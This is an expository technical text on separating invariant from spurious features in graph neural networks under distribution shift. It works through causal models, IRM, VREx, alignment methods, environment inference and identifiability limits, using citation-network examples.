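# Separating Invariant from Spurious Features in Graph Neural Networks under Distribution Shift

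## Graph neural networks, distribution shift, and the two kinds of feature

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of objects (nodes) with links between them (edges). It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, and a classifier predicts a label from that vector. GNNs tend to do well when new data resemble the training data, but accuracy often drops when the data change, for instance when a network trained on older papers has to classify newer ones. A common explanation is that the network learned correlations that held only in the training data.

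Some methods split each node's vector into two parts, one for features whose relation to the label stays the same under distribution shift and one for features whose relation changes. Whether such a split exists, and whether training will find it, depends on how the data are generated.

### Node classification on a citation network

Citation networks are the usual test bed. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and the label is the paper's subject. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on the whole graph but with labels for only a few nodes. Their version of Cora, a small citation network, has 2,708 papers in seven classes, each with a 1,433-entry vector that records its words. Training uses 20 labels per class. A larger network, ogbn-arxiv from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), covers computer-science papers in 40 subject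 areas and represents each paper by the average of numerical vectors for the words in its title and abstract. On that network, a model with no access to the citations classified 55.50% of test papers correctly, while a GNN classified 71.74% correctly. The citations therefore carry a good deal of information that is missing from these averaged word vectors.

GNNs use the edges through message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote one layer of it in a general form:

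$$m_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_u, e_{vu}), \qquad h_v' = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $h_v$ is the current vector of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours and $e_{vu}$ holds any features of the edge. The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, the sum pools the messages, and $U$ combines the pool with the node's own vector. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is a simple special case. Written for a single node, its layer is

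$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{\top} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\, \tilde d_u}}\Big)$$

where $\tilde d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer takes a weighted sum over the paper and its neighbours, mixes the coordinates of the result through $W$, and cuts off the negative part. With two layers, information arrives from two steps away, so the prediction for $v$ depends on its ego-graph: the node together with its neighbours up to that distance. The number of neighbours also enters the formula directly. A GCN can therefore pick up how many citations a paper has even if nobody supplies the count as a feature.

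Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss on the labelled nodes. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Minimising this average is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the baseline for every method that follows.

### What changes when the data change

Take a paper on databases. Its vocabulary points to its subject, and so does the fact that it mostly cites other database papers; suppose that both signals would work equally well in any year. Suppose also that in the training data the machine-learning papers happen to be the heavily cited ones. A network can then lower its training loss by treating a high citation count as a sign of machine learning. A few years later a wave of new machine-learning papers arrives that nobody has cited yet, and the rule misfires. Gui, Li and colleagues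 (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph data under distribution shift, used similar reasoning when they divided Cora by number of citation links: a paper's popularity should not determine its class. (Their measure is the node's degree, which in an undirected graph counts references made as well as citations received.)

An environment is a group of data drawn under the same conditions, such as the papers of one period. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give each environment $e$ its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$, and define the risk of a predictor $f$ there as its expected loss, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. The goal is

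$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

over all environments that might occur, whereas ERM minimises the average over the environments in the training set. The goal is out of reach without some restriction on $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Whatever two-class predictor a method returns, one can imagine an unseen environment where every label is the opposite of its output. Some part of the input has to keep its relation to the label.

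Ahuja and colleagues define that requirement formally. An invariant feature is a function $\Phi$ of the input that carries information about the label and for which $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)]$ is the same in every environment of $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. A spurious feature is a function $\Psi$ for which $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Psi(X^e)]$ differs between environments, though it predicts the label in some of them. In the citation example, vocabulary and the subjects of the cited papers make up $\Phi$, and the citation count is $\Psi$. Both definitions include unobserved environments, so a correlation that stayed the same in every training year is still spurious if it changes next year.

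Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes spurious features as task-irrelevant and related to the environment. They may be irrelevant to the task as a person understands it, but they predict the label in the training data, which makes them hard to separate from invariant features.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, show with a small linear model that ERM will use such a feature. Each paper has an invariant feature $x^1$ (they suggest the publication venue) and a spurious one $x^2$ (its citation index). The label $y$ is the average of $x^1$ over the paper and its neighbours, plus noise $n^1$ of variance one. The citation index is the average of the labels over the same group, plus noise $n^2$ of variance one, plus a term $\epsilon$ that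 depends on the environment and has standard deviation $\sigma$. A one-layer GNN predicts $y$ by putting weight $\theta_1$ on the averaged $x^1$ and $\theta_2$ on the averaged $x^2$. The desirable solution is $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$. Wu and colleagues' result is that ERM gives

$$\theta_1 = \frac{1+\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{1}{2+\sigma^2}$$

The algebra is easy to follow for a paper with no neighbours, where the averages drop out. Then $y = x^1 + n^1$ and $x^2 = y + n^2 + \epsilon$, and the prediction error is

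$$(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)\,x^1 + (\theta_2 - 1)\,n^1 + \theta_2\,(n^2 + \epsilon)$$

Setting $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$ removes the first term. The expected square of the rest is $(1-\theta_2)^2 + \theta_2^2(1+\sigma^2)$, which is smallest at $\theta_2 = 1/(2+\sigma^2)$. If $\sigma = 1$, a third of the weight goes to the citation index. If the environments hardly differ, nearly half does. More papers from the same environments would not remove this weight, because it minimizes the expected loss and is not due to sampling error. The citation index gets weight because it carries information about $n^1$, the part of the label that cannot be predicted from the venue.

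### Two causal pictures

Whether the spurious feature has anything to add in this way is the main dividing line in the theory. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, draw the line with a causal graph over four variables. $C$ and $S$ are latent causes, which nobody observes directly; $Y$ is the label and $E$ the environment. The environment acts on $S$ and leaves $C$ alone. Together $C$ and $S$ generate the observed graph, and $C$ determines the label. Chen and colleagues wrote this for whole graphs; for node classification the ego-graph takes the place of the graph. There are two versions:

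| Case | Causal structure | Equation for $S$ | Given $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative invariant features | $Y \leftarrow C \rightarrow S \leftarrow E$ | $S := f_{spu}(C, E)$ | $S$ is independent of $Y$ |
| Partially informative invariant features | $C \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow E$ | $S := f_{spu}(Y, E)$ | $S$ still depends on $Y$ |

In the citation example, let $C$ be the paper's topic and $S$ its popularity. Suppose that certain topics attract citations in certain years, and that the topic alone determines the label. Then the citation count adds no information about the label once the topic is known, so the invariant features are fully informative. Suppose instead that the label itself attracts readers, because people subscribe to a subject category and cite papers they find there. When a paper is on the border between databases and machine learning, a moderator decides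 its label, and its later citations give some evidence of that decision. The topic does not provide this evidence, so the invariant features are only partially informative.

The equations above omit noise terms, as Chen and colleagues do for simplicity, but the second case needs them. If $C$ determined $Y$ without noise, $S$ would add no information about $Y$ beyond what $C$ provides. Wu and colleagues' linear model is an example of the second case, with $n^1$ corresponding to the judgement call.

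Ahuja and colleagues think most human-labelled datasets belong to the fully informative case, because annotators base their labels on the object itself. Their exception is a blurred image, where an annotator may rely on the background. Subject labels on papers seem to fit the fully informative case too. But the definition concerns the features a model can compute from its input, and an average of word vectors omits much of a paper's content. A citation count might therefore give the model useful information, even if it would add nothing for a person who had read the text. The same corpus could fall under either case, depending on what the dataset records.

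### Covariate shift and concept shift

A second distinction concerns what differs between training and test data. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $P(Y, X) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, and either factor can move. Gui and colleagues define the two shifts as follows:

$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad P^{train}(X) \neq P^{test}(X), \quad P^{train}(Y \mid X) = P^{test}(Y \mid X)$$

$$\text{concept shift:}\quad P^{train}(Y \mid X) \neq P^{test}(Y \mid X), \quad P^{train}(X) = P^{test}(X)$$

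A covariate shift occurs if the training set holds mostly well-cited papers and the test set mostly uncited ones, but citation count is unrelated to subject in both. A concept shift occurs if heavily cited papers are mostly about machine learning in the training set and mostly about databases in the test set.

Real data don't fit the second definition exactly, as Gui and colleagues explain. They assume that the invariant part of the input fully determines the label, so that relation cannot change. The only way to create a concept shift is then to correlate the label with some other feature, such as the citation count. But the label is also correlated with the vocabulary, so the citation count becomes correlated with the vocabulary too, which changes the distribution of inputs.

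For example, suppose half the papers are about machine learning and half about databases, and half of all papers are heavily cited. In training, 90% of the heavily cited papers are about machine learning, and at test time 10% are. Heavily cited papers with machine-learning vocabulary then make up 45% of the training inputs and 5% of the test inputs. The probability of the label given the whole input stays the same, since the vocabulary determines the subject in both cases, but the probability of the label given the citation count changes. In this literature, concept shift mostly means this kind of change in a spurious correlation.

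The benchmark's environments also call for a little caution. In the causal graph, the environment affects the citation count. Gui and colleagues note in their appendix that this direction is reversed in the covariate splits of real datasets, because they sort existing papers into environments by the feature.

Han, Rangwala and Ning (2024) object in *DeCaf* that both definitions treat a node's features and links as a single unit. People may start to write differently while their citing habits stay the same, or the reverse. In their model, each node has a hidden "true nature" that produces its features, links and label. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of true natures. The two kinds of concept shift are changes in how true natures produce features and changes in how they produce links. All of these shifts alter the label's relation to features and links together, but at least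 one of its separate relations, to features or to links, stays the same. This is a reason to keep features and links separate for as long as possible, which ordinary message passing does not do.

### Why single nodes are harder than images or molecules

Molecules in a dataset are separate graphs, and a study can treat each one as an independent draw. The stable signal may even be in a removable piece, such as a functional group. A citation network is usually one connected graph. Wu and colleagues break such a graph into ego-graphs, one per node, to get something like separate examples, and assume that each label depends only on its own ego-graph and the environment. The resulting input-label pairs are workable, but their inputs overlap. Two papers linked by a citation appear in each other's ego-graphs, so there are fewer independent examples than nodes.

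A single graph often provides only one environment, or at least no record of which environment each node belongs to. Methods such as IRM and VREx, which learn invariance by comparing environments, then have nothing to compare. Chen and colleagues point out that labelling environments on graphs takes expert knowledge, and that random groups can't replace those labels because they are equivalent to ordinary mini-batches. Citation data are easier to divide than most, because papers have dates. But the spurious correlation may not depend on the year, and Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *CGRL* that a chosen partition can introduce artificial shifts.

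Message passing adds a difficulty that images don't have. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, describe it with a model much like Wu and colleagues':

$$Y^e = (\tilde A^e)^k X_1 + n_1, \qquad X_2^e = (\tilde A^e)^m\, Y^e + n_2 + \epsilon^e$$

Multiplying by the matrix $\tilde A^e$ takes a weighted sum over each node and its neighbours. So $k$ is the number of steps over which the stable features $X_1$ influence a label, and $m$ is the number of steps over which labels influence the spurious features $X_2$. Without a graph, the matrix terms disappear and a learner only has to put zero weight on $X_2$, but with a graph it must also aggregate $X_1$ over the right distance. A GCN has a fixed depth, and Wang and colleagues note that it cannot recover the true pattern if that depth differs from $k$.

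The same equations show how stable and unstable signals get mixed. A neighbour's citation count depends partly on the labels around it, including the label of the paper under study. Summing over neighbours therefore brings in information about that label through unstable features. The matrix $W$ then mixes vocabulary and citation signals into every hidden coordinate, and the ReLU discards part of the mixture. All of this happens before any module tries to separate stable from unstable features, and after the sum, each neighbour's contribution can't be identified from the paper's own vector. Lu and colleagues add that neighbours from other classes contaminate the stable features too.

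They also report an experiment on Cora with high-degree papers for training and low-degree papers as the shifted data. The mutual information between representation and label (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) swings up and down during training, but settles smoothly when there is no shift. Their plots cover only a plain GCN and one causal method on a single dataset, and don't establish that spurious features cause the instability.

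### The two-branch objective

The methods that split the representation differ in detail, but most of them can be read as variations on one training objective. The GNN computes a vector for node $v$, and two small modules turn it into an invariant branch $z^{inv}_v$ and a spurious branch $z^{spu}_v$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred}(z^{inv}, y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{sep}(z^{inv}, z^{spu}) + \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{spu}(z^{spu})$$

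where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive numbers that set how much each added term counts.

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{pred}$ is the usual cross-entropy, computed from the invariant branch alone, and it trains that branch to be useful for the task. Training with this loss alone would be ERM with an extra, unused vector, and the invariant branch would encode the citation count along with every other feature that helps prediction.

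The separation penalty $\mathcal{L}_{sep}$ grows with the overlap between the two branches, which different methods measure as an inner product, a correlation or a more general form of statistical dependence. It is meant to stop both branches from encoding the same signal, so that anything the spurious branch encodes is removed from the invariant one. In both versions of the causal graph, however, $S$ descends from $C$, directly or through the label, so the two are normally dependent in the training data. A penalty that forces the branches to be fully independent therefore imposes a condition that $C$ and $S$ themselves do not satisfy.

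The term $\mathcal{L}_{spu}$ trains the spurious branch on a task, such as predicting the label or the environment, or helping to reconstruct the input. Without this term, the spurious branch can output zeros for every paper. Because a zero vector is orthogonal to everything and a constant is independent of everything, the separation penalty then vanishes even though the invariant branch still encodes the citation count.

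Unless $\mathcal{L}_{spu}$ uses environment labels, the objective does not identify which signals are stable. In the partially informative case, it encourages the network to put the citation count in the invariant branch, because the count lowers the prediction loss even after the network has made full use of the vocabulary. A solution with vocabulary and citations in the invariant branch, and some unrelated property of the text in the other, could score better on all three terms than the intended split. Ruling out this solution requires something outside the objective, either several environments, a suitable architecture or an assumption about the data.

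Published objectives vary this template. Lu and colleagues split the representation into a part for structure common to a class and a part for interference between classes. Their four training terms draw nodes of the same class together, push different classes apart, reconstruct the graph, and predict the label. *Invariant Graph Learning Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses a single representation, trained to keep as much information about the label and as little about the input graph as possible, aiming to discard the spurious part. In *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025) observe that representations trained to be invariant often retain spurious components, and attribute this to the classical information measures used in earlier objectives. They instead maximise the information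 about the label that the invariant and spurious subgraphs share, and add terms that keep the two subgraphs apart.

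## When invariant features can be identified from training data

Suppose every paper in the training set is labelled with its year, and heavily cited papers are mostly about machine learning in one year but much less often in the next. This change is evidence that citation count is a spurious feature for predicting a paper's topic, but a learner can use it only if the two years are kept separate in training. Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and Krueger and colleagues' variance risk extrapolation (VREx) turn this comparison into a training loss. Both were proposed for data without a graph.

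### Comparing environments with IRM and VREx

Both objectives treat the network as a feature extractor $\phi$ followed by a classifier $w$, and add a penalty with weight $\beta$ to the average loss over training environments. IRMv1 is the version of IRM that people use in practice:

$$\text{IRMv1:}\quad \min_{w,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\mathcal{L}(w\circ\phi(X^e), Y^e) + \beta\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,\mathcal{L}(w\circ\phi(X^e), Y^e)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

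$$\text{VREx:}\quad \min_{w,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathcal{L}(w\circ\phi(X^e), Y^e)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big[\mathcal{L}(w\circ\phi(X^e), Y^e)\big]$$

IRM searches for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. This search is hard to do directly, so IRMv1 uses a simpler check. It multiplies the network's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and measures the slope of each environment's loss with respect to $w$. If the slope is not zero, larger or smaller outputs would fit that environment better, so the shared classifier is not optimal there. VREx compares only the environments' losses and penalises any difference between them.

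The linear model of Wu and colleagues illustrates the two requirements. Suppose again that a paper has no neighbours, and that the variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the environment's effect on the citation index is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. With $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, the loss is $(1-\theta_2)^2 + 2\theta_2^2$ in the first and $(1-\theta_2)^2 + 5\theta_2^2$ in the second. ERM minimises the average of the two losses, which gives the citation index a weight of 2/9 and results in losses of 0.70 and 0.85. The losses differ by $3\theta_2^2$, so VREx can make them equal only by giving the index no weight. IRMv1 also gives the index no weight, because its slope contains the term $\theta_2^2\sigma_e^2$, which differs between the environments unless $\theta_2 = 0$.

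The invariant predictor's loss is 1 in both environments, which is higher than ERM's in either. It does better than ERM only in a new environment where $\sigma_e^2$ exceeds 7. VREx also needs a heavy penalty, since even at $\beta = 1000$ it leaves a weight of about 0.055 on the citation index.

Wang and colleagues prove that both penalties lead to the invariant features when their linear model has no graph. They prove the same for covariate shift, where the spurious feature $X_2$ changes with the environment but is unrelated to the label. Their main result is about the model with a graph.

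### Why the comparison can fail on a graph

In the graph version, the label depends on the stable feature $X_1$ summed over $k$ hops, while the network sums it over $s$ hops. Set $\theta_2 = 0$, so that the network ignores the spurious feature altogether. IRMv1 then requires, in every environment,

$$\theta_1^2\,\big((\tilde A^e)^s X_1\big)^{\top}(\tilde A^e)^s X_1 \;-\; \theta_1\,\big((\tilde A^e)^k X_1\big)^{\top}(\tilde A^e)^s X_1 = 0$$

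Apart from $\theta_1 = 0$, which predicts nothing, the only solution is

$$\theta_1 = \frac{\big((\tilde A^e)^k X_1\big)^{\top}(\tilde A^e)^s X_1}{\big((\tilde A^e)^s X_1\big)^{\top}(\tilde A^e)^s X_1}$$

This is the least-squares coefficient for predicting the true pattern from the network's representation. It equals 1 in every environment if $s = k$, but otherwise depends on $\tilde A^e$, and so on how the papers in environment $e$ cite each other.

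Take $k = 2$ and $s = 1$, and two environments in which every paper has exactly two links. Each layer then computes a plain average over three papers.

- In the first environment, papers form closed triangles. One round of averaging already covers the whole triangle and a second round changes nothing, so the representation equals the true pattern and $\theta_1 = 1$.
- In the second, papers form a long ring. One round gives weight 1/3 to the paper and to each neighbour. Two rounds give weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9 to five consecutive papers. If the values of $x^1$ are independent with mean zero and variance one, the covariance of the two averages is $\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{2}{9}+\frac{3}{9}+\frac{2}{9}\right) = \frac{7}{27}$, and the variance of the one-round average is $\frac{9}{27}$. So $\theta_1 = 7/9$.

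No single non-zero coefficient satisfies IRMv1 in both environments, even though $x^1$ is perfectly stable and the number of links never changes. A second layer would fix this, because setting $s = k = 2$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Without the second layer, the spurious feature $X_2$ is useful to the network because it pools the labels of surrounding papers, which carry information from further away than one layer can reach.

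VREx can equalise the two losses in this example with $\theta_1 = 2/3$ and $\theta_2 = 0$. But 2/3 isn't the best coefficient in either environment, and an environment with a third kind of wiring would generally have a different loss. Equal losses therefore don't guarantee that the label has the same relation to the representation in every environment.

That matters for an apparent contradiction in the literature. Wu and colleagues prove for their graph example that the variance of the losses is smallest only at $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$. They also argue more generally that reducing the variance reduces the information the environment carries about the label once the representation is known. Wang and colleagues reply that the inequality behind the general argument is too loose to guarantee this. A simpler explanation for the example is that its labels depend on one hop and its network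 averages over one hop, so the depths already match.

Unlike a GCN, some networks can learn how far to aggregate. A graph attention network (GAT), for instance, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified network of this sort and state that the IRMv1 and VREx objectives have more than one solution, including some with $s \neq k$ and $\theta_2 \neq 0$. They state a matching result for covariate shift.

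This claim is only that bad solutions exist, with no probability that training ends up in one. The formal statements also cover the penalties without the average loss, and they identify solutions by setting derivatives to zero, which does not establish that these points are minima. The network is linear and the task is regression with squared error.

Two steps in the proofs are also doubtful. The VREx theorem includes $\theta_2 = 0$ among the solutions, but the last line of its proof rules it out. That line is probably the mistake, since $\theta_2 = 0$ satisfies both equations in the theorem. The more serious problem is in the proof that training need not correct a wrong depth. The proof relies on the claim that when the derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ vanishes, the derivatives with respect to the aggregation weights vanish too. This claim is derived by equating the derivative of the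 representation with the representation itself. The two aren't equal in general, because each layer adds a node's own part and its neighbours' part, each with its own weight, so the derivative with respect to the neighbours' weight contains only the neighbours' part.

The calculation for a fixed, wrong depth does not depend on any of this and is the more secure half of the result. It is consistent with the benchmark runs of Wang and colleagues, in which IRM and VREx each came within one percentage point of ERM's average OOD accuracy, but so are many other explanations.

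### Aligning papers of the same class

Their remedy, Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment (CIA), compares representations where VREx compares losses. It takes pairs of nodes with the same label from different environments and pulls their vectors together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CIA} = \mathbb{E}_{e \neq e'}\ \mathbb{E}_c\ \mathbb{E}_{(i,j)\in\Omega_c^{e,e'}}\big[\mathcal{D}(\phi(i), \phi(j))\big]$$

Here $\Omega_c^{e,e'}$ is the set of pairs of class-$c$ nodes with one in $e$ and the other in $e'$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is Euclidean distance. For example, a database paper from 2005 and one from 2010 should get similar vectors. If one has many citations and the other has few, the network can only bring their vectors together by leaving out the citation count. MatchDG, an earlier method for data without a graph, uses a similar idea.

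The proof for the linear network has two steps. First, the difference between the representations of two aligned nodes contains $\theta_2$ times a mixture of noise and environment effects. Nothing else in the representation can cancel this term, so minimising the distance forces the spurious contribution to zero. Second, the prediction now depends only on $X_1$, and its loss is lowest at $\theta_1 = 1$ and $s = k$. Without alignment, the spurious feature could compensate for a wrong depth. The prediction loss is also necessary, because a network that outputs zero for every node satisfies the alignment term perfectly.

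All this assumes that the causal pattern of each class is stable across environments. For example, the features of the text and references that make a paper a database paper must look alike in every period. This is harder to accept for a field whose methods change quickly. A class may also contain several subfields, and CIA penalises the harmless variety among them because it cannot distinguish it from spurious differences. On a synthetic graph, increasing the alignment weight eventually reduced CIA to random guessing. The alignment term also does not penalise a spurious feature that takes the same value for a class in every training environment, so the model can still rely on it.

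### Neighbours' labels in place of environment labels

CIA needs environment labels. CIA-LRA, where the added letters stand for Localized Reweighting Alignment, aligns pairs of the same class without them. Wang and colleagues use the labels of a node's neighbours to guess which pairs differ mainly in spurious features. For two nodes $i$ and $j$ of class $c$, the weight is

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{Norm}\left(\frac{r^{\text{diff}}_{ij}}{d(i,j)\; r^{\text{same}}_{ij}}\right), \qquad r^{\text{same}}_{ij} = \big|r_i^c - r_j^c\big|, \qquad r^{\text{diff}}_{ij} = \sum_{c' \neq c}\big|r_i^{c'} - r_j^{c'}\big|$$

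where $r_i^c$ is the share of $i$'s neighbours that belong to class $c$, $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps between the nodes, and Norm rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1. The method considers only pairs within a few steps of each other, and it also learns a mask that weakens some edges.

For example, three database papers might each be two steps from the others. The neighbours of the first are 60% database, 30% machine-learning and 10% theory papers. For the second the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and for the third they are 20%, 60% and 20%. Between the first and second papers, $r^{\text{same}}$ is 0.1 and $r^{\text{diff}}$ is 0.6, so the weight before rescaling is $0.6/(2 \times 0.1) = 3$. Between the first and third, both differences are 0.4 and the weight is 0.5. The method therefore aligns the first pair much more strongly. The papers in that pair have similar shares of database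 neighbours but different shares of machine-learning and theory neighbours, and the method treats the latter difference as spurious.

Whether information from neighbours in other classes is spurious depends on the network. A database paper that cites theory may belong to a recognisable branch of database research, in which case its theory references help to classify it. If there are only two classes and the shares add up to one, $r^{\text{diff}}$ and $r^{\text{same}}$ are always equal, so the weight depends on distance alone. The method also needs enough labelled neighbours to compute the shares, and in Kipf and Welling's version of Cora, only about one paper in twenty has a training label.

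To support the proxies, Wang and colleagues measured how features change along paths through Cora and Arxiv. They took spurious features from a model trained to predict the environment and invariant features from a model trained with VREx. The spurious features changed faster within about five to ten steps, which is why the method aligns only nearby pairs. Differences in other-class neighbours also correlated with differences in the spurious features, and differences in the share of same-class neighbours correlated with differences in the invariant features. But they acknowledge that, by their own theorem, the features a VREx model learns may include spurious ones. The plots therefore show that the proxies track the features learned by two trained models, which is weaker evidence than showing that they track the true invariant and spurious features.

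They also derive an upper bound on OOD error. One term of the bound grows with the difference between training and test papers in how many neighbours come from each of the other classes. The bound assumes a network that averages the neighbours once, with fixed weights, and only an informal argument connects the bound to the representations that CIA-LRA learns.

### Generated and inferred environments

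Other methods keep the comparison between environments and try to manufacture the environments. Wu and colleagues do this with Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM). It trains $K$ generators, each of which edits the links of the one available graph. Generator $k$ produces the adjacency matrix

$$A^k = A + B^k \circ (\bar A - A)$$

where $\bar A$ marks all the pairs without a link and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A one in $B^k$ flips the corresponding pair: it deletes the link if there is one and adds it if there isn't. A cap limits the number of edits.

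The generators are trained to make edits that maximise the variance of the GNN's loss across the $K$ graphs, while the GNN is trained to minimise that variance plus the average loss. Flipping a link is a yes-or-no choice and has no derivative, so the generators are trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes choices more likely when they raise the variance.

Every edited graph keeps the original labels, so EERM treats any link that a generator changes as irrelevant to the paper's subject. An edit that removes a database paper's database references therefore produces a misleading example. The generators don't change the words or other node features, so a spurious node feature varies only when the edits change which neighbours it comes from. Wang and colleagues add that a large variance in loss need not come from a large difference in spurious features. Under Wu and colleagues'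 guarantee, a representation solves the OOD problem if it holds as much information about the label as possible and its relation to the label is the same in all environments. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the generated graphs resemble the environments where a model will be used.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Node Representation Learning under Distribution Shifts with Multiple Latent Environments*, assume instead that the graph already mixes several environments and try to recover them. Their method, INL, repeats three steps during training:

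1. A GNN assigns each link a weight between 0 and 1, and a shared mask does the same for each feature. The weighted graph is the invariant part of each ego-graph, and what remains is the variant part.
2. A second GNN sorts the nodes into a chosen number of clusters, so that the variant links are dense within clusters and sparse between them. These clusters serve as environments.
3. A third GNN and a classifier predict the label from the invariant part, with a penalty on differences between the clusters.

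The loss in the last step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\,[R^e] + \lambda\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\mathrm{Var}_{e}(\nabla_\theta R^e)\big)$$

The penalty is zero if the loss on every cluster has the same gradient with respect to the network's weights, whereas the IRMv1 penalty is zero if rescaling the network's output would not lower the loss on any cluster.

The clustering relies on homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to link to each other. Papers from the same period cite each other, so their links may reveal the period, but papers on the same subject probably cite each other more consistently. If the clusters follow subjects, each supposed environment consists mostly of one class, and comparing clusters reveals little about distribution shift. The quality of the clusters also depends on the variant part, which the network learns by comparing those same clusters.

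Li and colleagues prove that the best invariant subgraph gives the best predictor under shift if certain conditions hold, including independence between the invariant and variant parts. The two causal graphs in the previous section normally violate this independence condition. The theorem also takes the best invariant subgraph as given and does not establish whether the three steps find it.

### Why pooled data are not enough

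Wu and colleagues remark that the OOD problem is impossible to solve without prior knowledge or structural assumptions. They don't prove this, but a small example does. Suppose there are two equally common subjects and two years with equally many papers. A paper's vocabulary and its citation count each point to one of the subjects. Within each year, given the true subject, whether the vocabulary is right is independent of whether the citation count is right. The table shows how often each is right in two possible worlds.

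| | First year | Second year | Both years pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: vocabulary | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| World A: citation count | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| World B: vocabulary | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| World B: citation count | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Vocabulary is the invariant feature in world A and the spurious one in world B. Without the years, the two worlds look identical. In each, both signals are right for 64% of papers, only the vocabulary for 16%, only the citation count for 16%, and neither for 4%. Any procedure that receives the pooled data must give the same answer in both worlds, so it gets one of them wrong. More papers or a larger network won't help. Generating or inferring environments first won't help either, because the procedure computes them from the same pooled data.

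The general result in *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) is that invariant features cannot be learned without an environment partition unless one adds assumptions or further information. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), Chen, Bian and colleagues reached the same conclusion for whole graphs and for methods that generate or infer environments.

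In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that unlabeled data cannot reveal the independent factors behind them. For example, rotating two independent normal variables with equal variance by 45 degrees produces another pair of independent normal variables, each a mixture of the originals. A penalty that rewards independence scores both pairs equally. The theorem doesn't apply directly to node classification, where some labels are available, but it gives reason to doubt that making two branches independent is enough to give them their intended meaning.

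### Assumptions that would restore identifiability

None of these results rules out using extra information. *ZIN* uses auxiliary variables, such as time or place, to partition the data into environments. Roughly, the variable must not alter the relation between the label and the invariant features, and it must be informative enough to expose a change in every spurious one. In the table above, the year meets both conditions.

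The 2023 paper proposes GALA, a method for whole graphs that needs no recorded variable but makes two assumptions about the training data. Variation sufficiency means that each spurious feature's relation to the label differs between at least two training environments. Variation consistency means that the spurious correlation is either stronger than the invariant one in every training environment or weaker in every one. GALA trains an assistant model that is sensitive to the spurious features, and uses whether its predictions are correct in place of environment labels. The data in the table violate the consistency assumption, because the citation count in world A is the better signal in the first year and the worse one in the second.

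A citation network could easily violate this assumption in the same way. Citations take time to accumulate, so the citation count may be very informative for older papers but almost uninformative for recent ones, while a paper's vocabulary is available immediately. Which of the two is more informative might also vary by subject. Neither problem would be visible in the pooled data.

Publication dates don't automatically satisfy the conditions, though they seem a safer basis because they are recorded rather than inferred. Authors may change which subject category they choose for the same kind of work, and then even the relation between a paper's content and its label changes over time. For measurable features, such as citation count, one can at least check how the relation to the label changes from year to year. This check isn't possible for a feature that exists only as a direction in the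 network's hidden vectors.

Published comparisons make little use of dates. Li and colleagues train on Arxiv papers from before 2011 and test on papers from 2014 onwards, but they run IRM and VREx on randomly formed groups, which can't replace real environments. Those scores therefore don't show how either method would perform with real years. Splitting the older papers by year would be a fairer test, although it wouldn't expose a correlation that held steady until 2011 and broke down afterwards.

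## Orthogonality and decorrelation penalties

The simplest separation penalty for the two-branch objective pushes the branches toward orthogonality. Papers on graph neural networks use "orthogonal" for several different conditions, and a network can satisfy one while violating another.

### Inner products, covariances and clusters

Suppose there are $n$ papers. A per-node penalty takes the two branch vectors of each paper and pushes their inner product towards zero:

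$$\mathcal{L}_{node} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\big(z_v^{inv}\cdot z_v^{spu}\big)^2$$

Both branches need the same number of coordinates, $p$, and the penalty costs about $np$ multiplications.

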